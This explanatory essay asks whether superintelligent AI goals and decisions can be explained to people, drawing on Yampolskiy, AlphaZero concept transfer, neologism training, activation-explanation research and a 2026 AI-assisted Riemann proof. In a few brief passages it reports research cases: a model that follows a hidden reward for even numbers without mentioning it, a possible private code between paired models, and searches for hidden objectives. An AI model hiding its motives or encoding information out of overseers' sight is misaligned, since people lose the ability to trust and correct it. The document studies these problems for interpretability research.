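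Explanations that would be too complex for people are usually simplified by leaving out details. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that this always makes them less accurate. His example is a system that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. A list of all 100 facts and the network's weights would help nobody, so the system gives only the one or two facts that counted most. The others also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

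For example, suppose the system adds up points and approves any application with a total above zero. A high income adds 3 points and good savings add 2, but each of the other 98 facts subtracts 0.06, or 5.88 in all. The total is −0.88, so the system refuses. Someone told only about income and savings, the two most important facts, would have expected it to approve.

Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions made by advanced AI will be unexplainable and some will be incomprehensible. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no person could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. He supports the first conclusion with a counting argument from the theory of data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits (000, 001 and so on) but only seven shorter strings, including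 the empty one. If every three-digit string were given a shorter code, at least two would share a code and couldn't be told apart. The same argument applies at any length, so some strings of every length can't be shortened without losing information. A decision, together with the data and model behind it, can also be written as a string, so Yampolskiy reasons that some decisions will have no shorter explanation that keeps everything relevant.

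The counting is correct, but it shows only that some possible strings can't be shortened. It doesn't establish whether any particular decision or goal is one of them, and "make paperclips" clearly isn't. Yampolskiy also uses a stronger argument, which matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs. Since Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof within a given system, Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He acknowledges that this matching needn't preserve what the decisions mean, so we can learn little from it about real decisions.

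Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy is also higher than people need. Nobody has a fully accurate account of a friend's goals, yet most people predict their friends fairly well. One of his examples suggests a better standard, which is whether an explanation leads to correct predictions. Asked where babies come from, parents may say that a seed from daddy joins an egg from mummy in her tummy, or that a stork brings them. The seed story leaves out almost everything, but a child who believes it will correctly expect the baby to come from its mother, while a child who believes the stork story may wrongly expect a bird to deliver it.

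Someone who knows only the main facts about a superintelligence's goals may predict its ordinary choices and miss the most important one. If an explanation gives two details of those goals and leaves out 98, a system searching for the best of a billion possible worlds could choose one where the 98 together outweigh the two.

One response is to accept a slightly worse system if it is clearer. Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, but thinks people should discourage this design because passing over the best decision could itself be unsafe. A hospital might reasonably want the best diagnosis even if nobody can follow the reasoning. But when a choice is irreversible and affects everyone, a second-best plan that people can check seems safer than a supposedly better one they have to take on trust.

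### Explanatory optimism

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have to assume that people can understand at least some of what they find there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state this assumption precisely. People already know some of the concepts a machine uses. Others are machine concepts, distinctions for which people have no word or ready idea. People might learn some of these through effort, good explanation or translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call any that remain effectively untranslatable into human terms "alien concepts".

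The strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour, and the weak version that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", roughly a group of minds that can all understand one another's explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to how universal computers can imitate one another, and credit Deutsch with the idea. They don't say how to tell whether a superintelligence and a person belong to the same class, which is more or less what Shmi and hen were arguing about.

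They call the principle a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. Because people have limited memory, speed and attention, the strong version claims only that they could understand given sufficient time, concise explanations, and aids such as memory devices. The_Duck's idea has no concise version, so it would fail the second condition. If memory devices could hold the 100,000 pages in a form that a person could think with, the person might understand the idea after all, but Shmi would probably count that as making the person smarter first.

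The weak version could hide the same kind of failure as a good overall score in the ranking test. People might understand the reasons for 99% of a system's important choices, but if the other 1% depended on an alien concept, those choices might include what the system would do once nobody could switch it off.

The strong version would be true even if only a few specialists could understand a system's goals, after years of work with the best tools available. Everyone else would still depend on those specialists for a popular explanation. But they could question several human experts, who could check one another's accounts, instead of relying on the superintelligence alone.

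## Machine concepts taught to people: AlphaZero's chess and newly coined words

Chess endgame tables contain perfect decisions that even the best players can't explain. The tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings, and give the result of perfect play from each position and the number of moves needed to reach it.

Programmers build a table backwards, starting from every position in which Black is already checkmated. Any position where White can reach one of these in a single move is a win in one. If every move Black has leads to a win in one, Black is lost, and any position where White can move to one of these lost positions is a win in two. They repeat these steps until they find no new wins, then do the same for Black. The remaining positions are draws. To play a won position perfectly, White always picks a move that reduces the number of moves left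 until checkmate.

Checkmate is an easy goal to explain. But some of these wins take more than 500 moves, and a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) can follow one for hundreds of moves without seeing why one move wins and a similar one doesn't. One sentence about checkmate would be enough for a perfect score on a test of ranking finished games, but the grandmaster might have to guess if the test used two unfinished positions, one a win in 400 moves and the other a draw.

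Even the sentence about checkmate omits the tournament rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A table that ignores this rule will list moves that lead to wins the opponent could prevent by claiming a draw.

A winning move in an endgame table may have no full explanation shorter than a list of every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. A computer can check them all with a lot of memory and no insight, so endgame tables are poor evidence that clever systems have ideas beyond human reach. Better evidence would be a system that plays superbly in positions it has not encountered before, where it can't look up the answer.

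### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Much of what it learned was still familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers recovered many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people don't have.

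1. **Pick difficult positions.** They compared two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move.
2. **Compare lines of play.** AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the line it preferred and several that it rejected.
3. **Find a direction.** The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. In the layer they studied most, the list has 16,384 entries. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, such that multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step: v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected). For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.
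4. **Keep it simple.** Among the weights that work, they chose those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose each list had only three numbers. The preferred line passes through (2, 5, 1) and then (4, 5, 0), while the rejected line passes through (1, 5, 3) and then (2, 6, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) score the preferred line 2 and 4 and the rejected line 1 and 2, so they pass. If the first number rose with the room White's pieces have, the concept would be something like gaining space. But the method produces only the weights, so somebody still has to work out what they mean.

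The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the inequality held on new positions 99% of the time for concepts that describe which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from another chess program.

The researchers then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took a half-trained AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and compared how well the internal patterns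 from each set could reproduce the concept. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

A concept is "novel" here if it is poorly represented in the AlphaZero network's encoding of human games. A player may still have had the idea before, and Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to known ones.

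### What four grandmasters learned

The students in the main experiment were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

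The researchers taught the concepts entirely by example, as chess coaches often do with themed puzzles, and relied on the players to spot the pattern without being told what the concepts were. The published scores are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
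| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues list the last gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. Together the four went from 25% to 47%.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, where Black could chase it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left Black's king less protected. In one continuation, White could now give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

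The researchers tried to describe this concept in words, writing that it seems to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but they warned that this description might not capture it. The description fits thousands of ordinary plans, so a strong player who had read nothing else would hardly play differently. The experiment therefore gives fairly encouraging evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, but little support for teaching them through a popular explanation.

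The numbers are also small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that split and average imply at least about 0.3 if each concept counts once. Luck alone would still rarely produce such a gain, but the result is less certain than the reported error suggests.

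A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. All the grandmasters had the lesson before they tried the second set, and none studied ordinary AlphaZero positions instead. The researchers did train the student network on random positions for comparison, and it learned much less from them than from a concept's own examples. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for slow, strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they argue that top players look for unobvious ideas anyway.

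Many of the candidates that the filters rejected were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so their rejection doesn't mean that 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows is unteachable. The experiment can't show how much is unteachable, because the researchers gave people only concepts that another network had learned, and gave them only to players in the top 0.004% of the world rankings.

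On the other hand, the lesson was short, and the scoring may have missed some of what the players learned. In their notes on the second set, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. They could recognise the idea but didn't trust it enough to act on it. They might have done better with more time, or if they could have tried their own moves against AlphaZero and seen its replies.

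Old priorities were hard to give up. In one concept, AlphaZero plays a pawn down in exchange for space and active pieces. A grandmaster found its move in one of the first puzzles, but in the second set he or she rejected the correct pawn advance because Black could keep the extra pawn. AlphaZero had evaluated the rook Black needed to keep that pawn as badly placed.

The 2023 version also notes two ways AlphaZero's play differs from how people try to win. Its training didn't reward quick wins, so it sometimes takes a slow one where a person would simplify the position and finish. It also assumes the opponent will play perfectly, whereas people in a drawn position often complicate the game and hope for a mistake. A reader who knew only that AlphaZero's goal is to win would probably expect it to hurry and set traps.

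### The case for new words

The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they were learning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need names for machine concepts, and that their existing words are likely to mislead them. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

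A useful word also has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to tell the listener something. A word for one exact arrangement of chairs around a table would be too specific, and "thing" is almost too general. They think a complete account of a network's wiring is also too specific.

One objection is that people can describe any concept with the words they have. The three researchers reply that they may be able to, but the descriptions could be very long. Someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one would find conversation slow, and she couldn't form words like "houseboat". The same reasoning applies to the hundred levels of concepts that Armok_GoB imagined, each defined in terms of the level below. If people could learn the first level well enough to name its concepts, they could use those names to learn the second, and would never need to read the full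 translation.

Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Today's language models do share far more concepts with people than earlier ones did. But a system that surpasses people does things they don't yet know how to do, so the gap could widen again, as it did with AlphaZero.

People can learn a name for a concept without understanding it, as the three researchers admit. An English speaker can learn to say the Korean word *jeong*, for an affection that develops only over time, long before she can tell which friendships have it. In terms of the four grades, a new word by itself only lets people repeat it.

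### Training a new word into a language model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) coined words for a model and then asked it what the words meant. A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and initially gave it the same numbers as an existing neutral word.

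They then took 700 questions and added the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each question came with a response that showed the intended concept, such as flattery, and one that didn't. Training adjusted only the model's numbers for the new word, to make the first kind of response more likely and the second less likely.

To get a definition, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, or asked it twelve open questions and had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction. Gemma had seen examples of the concept but no description of it, yet the condensed instruction was often enough to reproduce the behaviour.

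They checked each definition by putting it in place of the new word and seeing whether the model still behaved the same way. The score is the share of the gap that the definition closes between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples:

(score with the definition − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

| Concept | New word | Full definition | Best synonym |
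|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Full definitions worked well except for the habit of saying "like", which the new word produced but its definition mostly did not. Single synonyms worked much less well, and many look like leftovers from the existing word that the new word was copied from. For example, the new word for wrong answers began as a copy of "single", and the model gave "small", "tiny" and "little" as its synonyms.

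Hewitt and colleagues trained a model, Gemma, to give one-sentence answers in response to a new word. In an informal trial, they asked the model about the word, and it listed "lack" as a synonym. When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap to the training examples, which averaged 1.2. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had taken no part in the training, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Another is "unrivaled", which produces noticeably more flattering answers.

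A definition can therefore pass the check and still mislead a person. The definition for wrong answers tells the model to be confused and enthusiastic or else brief and unhelpful, often with a random word or a string of characters. It made the model even more wrong than the training examples. But someone who read it would expect gibberish and might not watch for a fluent answer that was false. To find out whether a definition helps people, researchers would have to show it to them and ask which of several answers the new word would produce.

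These concepts already have English names, which is how the researchers knew what to train. They came closer to a real machine concept with a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can't see this quality by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. People could use the word to get these answers without knowing what quality they were asking for. Hewitt and colleagues scored definitions only for the seven simpler concepts.

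### Turning internal states into sentences

Coining a word requires examples of the concept, so somebody must already have an idea of what to look for. A method from 2026 avoids this by translating whatever a model's internal state contains at a given moment. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens to brain activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the second tries to recover the original numbers from the English alone.

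Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original activation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If those errors are 3 and 10, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after some initial practice on summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after training.

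The pair could in theory score well with a private code, in which words carry a meaning that only the second model picks up, much as "lack" did for Gemma. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the words' ordinary meanings.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and turned both versions back into numbers. They then added the difference to the model's internal state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time,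 and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

Another test was closer to a question about motives. The researchers asked the same model for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the explanations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and fed the difference back into the model, it gave odd numbers much more often.

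The main failure is that explanations contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring words. They advise being sceptical of any single factual claim.

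*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces the problem to the scoring, which does not penalize the false detail if the second model recovers the same numbers whether or not the explanation names the chronicle. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that further training made explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. In Anthropic's models the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count. Lek and colleagues slowed the increase by training on the whole range of activations that an explanation could fit, instead of a single one.

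In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) directly rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the explanations considerably more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is another way to avoid false claims.

An imperfect score also doesn't show what is missing from the text. A score of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation in the activations isn't recovered from the English. The missing part could be trivial detail or include a concept that English has no word for.

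Explanations of a model's activations can reveal information missing from its answers. Bazzani and Mossing had a small model, Qwen3-8B, guess a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It nearly always did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better still from the text alone, so in these cases a stronger model could find the same information without the explanations.

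Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests matters more for predicting a system's choices. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the explanation alone whether the mark had caused the mistake. The judge's success rate stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the improvements to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and others, who tried to predict whether changing a model's instructions would change its behaviour. Several methods of reading activations, including the one Bazzani and Mossing used, did no better than the transcript alone.

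### From skills to goals

Everyone in the chess experiment knew AlphaZero's terminal goal from the start. Schut and colleagues say that this goal, the best possible result, is the same in every position, and that the concepts in their study reflect the instrumental goals of particular plans. The grandmasters learned something about how AlphaZero wins, whereas someone studying a superintelligence might first have to find out what its terminal goal is.

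Most of the coined words name styles of writing. The closest to a word for a preference is one that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained to represent a model's own notion of a good response, which they used to see what kinds of answers the model favours. That concept is evaluative, but narrow. Each explanation of a model's activations covers a single moment, while a goal is visible in choices across many situations and may leave no trace at a moment when it isn't relevant. Auditors have still had some success using these explanations to look for hidden objectives.

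The design of the chess experiment would suit goals quite well. Researchers could replace the chess positions with pairs of outcomes, and AlphaZero's moves with the system's choices between them. They could test people on some pairs, show them the system's choices, and test them again on new pairs, while a control group studied pairs picked at random. This would be a ranking test with a baseline score, and people might learn a preference from it that nobody could put into words.

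However, it would need many examples. People can safely have AlphaZero analyse as many chess positions as they like, including very unbalanced ones, but they can't sample a superintelligence's biggest choices this way.

Selecting for teachable concepts would also do more damage with goals than with chess. A chess player can learn a few of AlphaZero's ideas, ignore the rest and still play better, but a person trying to predict which of two worlds a system will choose needs the concepts that determine the choice, including any that were filtered out as hard to teach.

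## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: a clear statement with an opaque proof

The grandmasters knew AlphaZero's goal but often couldn't see how its moves achieved it. In November 2026, mathematicians were in much the same position with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject. They had understood the hypothesis itself since 1859, and computers had now confirmed the proof, but nobody could fully explain how it worked, including the man who released it.

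### What the hypothesis says

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Primes get rarer among larger numbers and come at irregular intervals, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found a good way to estimate how many there are below any given number. Datta (2026) gives the example of primes below a million in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. There are 78,498 of them, and Gauss's method predicts about 78,627, which is 129 too many.

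The Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong this estimate can be. Bernhard Riemann expressed it using the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

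Few lay readers could do anything with that sentence. But an equivalent form, which Baez (2019), in *The Riemann Hypothesis (Part 1)*, discusses, is about the error in counting primes. One precise version is that for any x from 2,657 upwards, Gauss's estimate is wrong by less than

√x × ln x / 8π

where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. For a million, the limit is 1,000 × 13.8 / 25.1, or about 550, and the actual error of 129 is well within it. For a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, out of some 37.6 billion primes. If somebody announced a count of the primes below a trillion that differed from Gauss's estimate by two million, a reader with a calculator would know the count was wrong. She can make predictions about cases nobody has shown her, without knowing anything about why the hypothesis is true.

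### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969. Stepanov proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

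Stepanov's idea was to limit how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated zero. A polynomial whose highest power is x^1000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. (For example, (x − 3)² has the zero 3 twice.) If every solution of the equation is a zero of such a polynomial 20 times over, the equation has at most 1,000 / 20 = 50 solutions. The hard part is building the polynomial, and Stepanov used derivatives, from calculus, to make sure that the zeros repeated often enough.

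Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so this method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote he added that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

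Alpöge announced the result on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, spread over 175,187 files. The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the number. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that three days later Alpöge said the number had been a joke. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

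### What the computers checked

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel accepts only steps that follow logically from axioms or earlier steps. Nobody has to trust Claude or understand its reasoning, because the kernel would reject an invalid step whoever wrote it.

But Lean's kernel can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge had mistakenly written "every zero with a real part of 1/2 has a real part of 1/2", Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of it. Mathematicians had to rule out this kind of mistake themselves.

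They had a head start because a formal statement of the hypothesis already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this statement, which is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It amounts to one sentence: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge's proof used this statement, which specialists had reviewed before there was a proof.

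On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a web page by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, describes his own checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results the proof depends on and found no errors.

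Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested the meaning of the statement. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he checked whether the proof could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A mistake in the wording would probably have shown up in that check.

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also had a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had written without AI. In it, he also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Specialists can read the manuscript but haven't confirmed the proof, and Datta reports that it still had gaps. By contrast, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify Alpöge's proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew that proof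 was correct but didn't know what it was.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expected that his colleagues could eventually get the proof below 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps below 1,000. They worked faster than that suggests. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, MeteoWeb and Rubinstein between them describe these versions:

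| Date | Version | Length | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | A complete proof that nobody can follow |
| 21 November | Rubinstein's guide | 164 pages | A partial account in ordinary mathematics |
| 22 November | The guide's second version | 265 pages | A fuller account that rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| 25 November | Shortened Lean code | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | A complete proof, still in code |
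| By early December | Two expositions written largely with AI | 1,155 and 1,687 pages | Step-by-step arguments without a full human review |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | 6 pages | The central mechanism without the computational detail |

The guide grew by 101 pages in a day because Rubinstein added the objects that the proof constructs and stated exactly what he had left unexplained. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which is an upper bound on a sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. He then reduces the main inequality to the 13 hypotheses. A reader can follow the argument from those hypotheses to the conclusion, and rely on Lean to verify that the conclusion is true.

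Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the shorter code with Claude, and it proves the same five theorems as the original. They cut 99.6% of the lines in five days, which suggests that most of the original was clutter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cautions that shorter code isn't necessarily easier to understand, and 76,000 lines is still more than most mathematicians would want to read.

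Siniša Slijepčević, who led a team at the University of Zagreb, told srednja.hr, in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, that at least ten summaries of the main ideas appeared within a day. He said they covered only the surface 15 to 20% of the proof. The key idea was the exact construction of an object called the theta tower, which he compared to a very deep hole that somebody had to dig out layer by layer. To reach it, his team had several dozen AI agents work for four days, and mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep the agents from getting lost.

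Slijepčević said a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, though it would probably take several years. A reader can learn the main mechanism from six pages in an afternoon, but checking the proof would still require that longer work. He also said mathematicians agree that this isn't the elegant proof they hope for, which would show the real reason the hypothesis is true. He believes such a proof exists.

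### What three sentences teach

Most people will only ever read a much shorter account. According to Root.cz's three-sentence summary, paraphrased here, the proof connects the primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. It constructs mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. This conflict leads to estimates involving the exponent 1/2, the number that appears in the hypothesis.

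A small example shows how such a conflict can prove something. Zero is the only whole number from −999 to 999 that is divisible by 1,000. So we can prove that an unknown whole number is 0 by showing that it is in this range and divisible by 1,000. Stepanov's argument is similar, but uses repeated zeros instead of divisibility and the highest power instead of size.

Any attentive reader could repeat the three sentences, but recognizing the proof from them is harder. The reader could probably tell it from a proof that checked the zeros individually, but number theorists have long combined arguments about size with arguments about divisibility. For example, the best-known short proof that π isn't a fraction ends with a whole number that would have to lie between 0 and 1. A reader who had only the gist might mistake many unrelated arguments for this one.

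On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two further kinds of number system, called totally real fields and CM fields. The extension assumes three published theorems. A lay reader couldn't have predicted from the gist whether the method would work for these systems, or for any others. A number theorist might have made a good guess, since CM stands for the "complex multiplication" in the gist's first sentence. Nobody could use the gist to derive how long the chain of theta lifts should be, because it doesn't mention the chain.

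The lay reader can therefore use the statement to make predictions about primes, but she can do little with the explanation of the proof except repeat it. The statement is enough if she only wants to know how far a count of primes can be from Gauss's estimate.

### Half a page for a specialist

How much a short explanation teaches depends heavily on the reader. On 6 October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1, not necessarily 1/2. This limits the error in Gauss's estimate less tightly than the Riemann hypothesis does.

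The AI-written paper was 49 pages long, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* (Hindustan Times gives 199), and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. He thought the paper was poorly written and that any journal would have rejected it at once.

Bad writing probably explains some of the reduction in length. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, suggested another reason when he said that the proof combined many things people had already toyed with. Radziwiłł can name a familiar technique in a few words, and a specialist will fill in the pages of detail. A lay reader would get no more from his half page than from the three sentences about theta functions. Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used "completely different ingredients",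 so even specialists had less prior knowledge to draw on.

Similarly, a person might learn very little from a sentence about a goal that depends on a machine concept, even if the sentence is perfectly clear to another copy of the system.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Calegari used an analogy from Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's telling, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way.

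Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and he tells his students that understanding is the goal. In a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, which news.at's *Mathematik und KI* summarises, he proposed that authors should have to explain why a result is interesting and how it fits into the field. He and Conrad therefore seem to disagree mainly about whether the proof should have come out before the explanation. Events over the next two weeks favoured Calegari's view, since outsiders explained a good deal that Alpöge couldn't, though they also had to clear up a mess he could have spared them.

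HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports that Litt, in an interview recorded before the proof appeared, distinguished proofs people don't understand because nobody has explained them well from proofs that are too complex to read in a lifetime. Alpöge's files looked too complex, but the problem is turning out to be mostly poor explanation. Some chess endgame tables may really be too complex. When a system first produces an answer, it can be very hard to tell which kind it is.

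Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, letting the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He said that AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three on their own. People who find a proof themselves also learn which approaches fail and which steps matter. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, and Alpöge's code lacked much of it. For example, Slijepčević says some of the code's key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, but the code contained no mention of this, and people noticed it only when they interpreted the proof.

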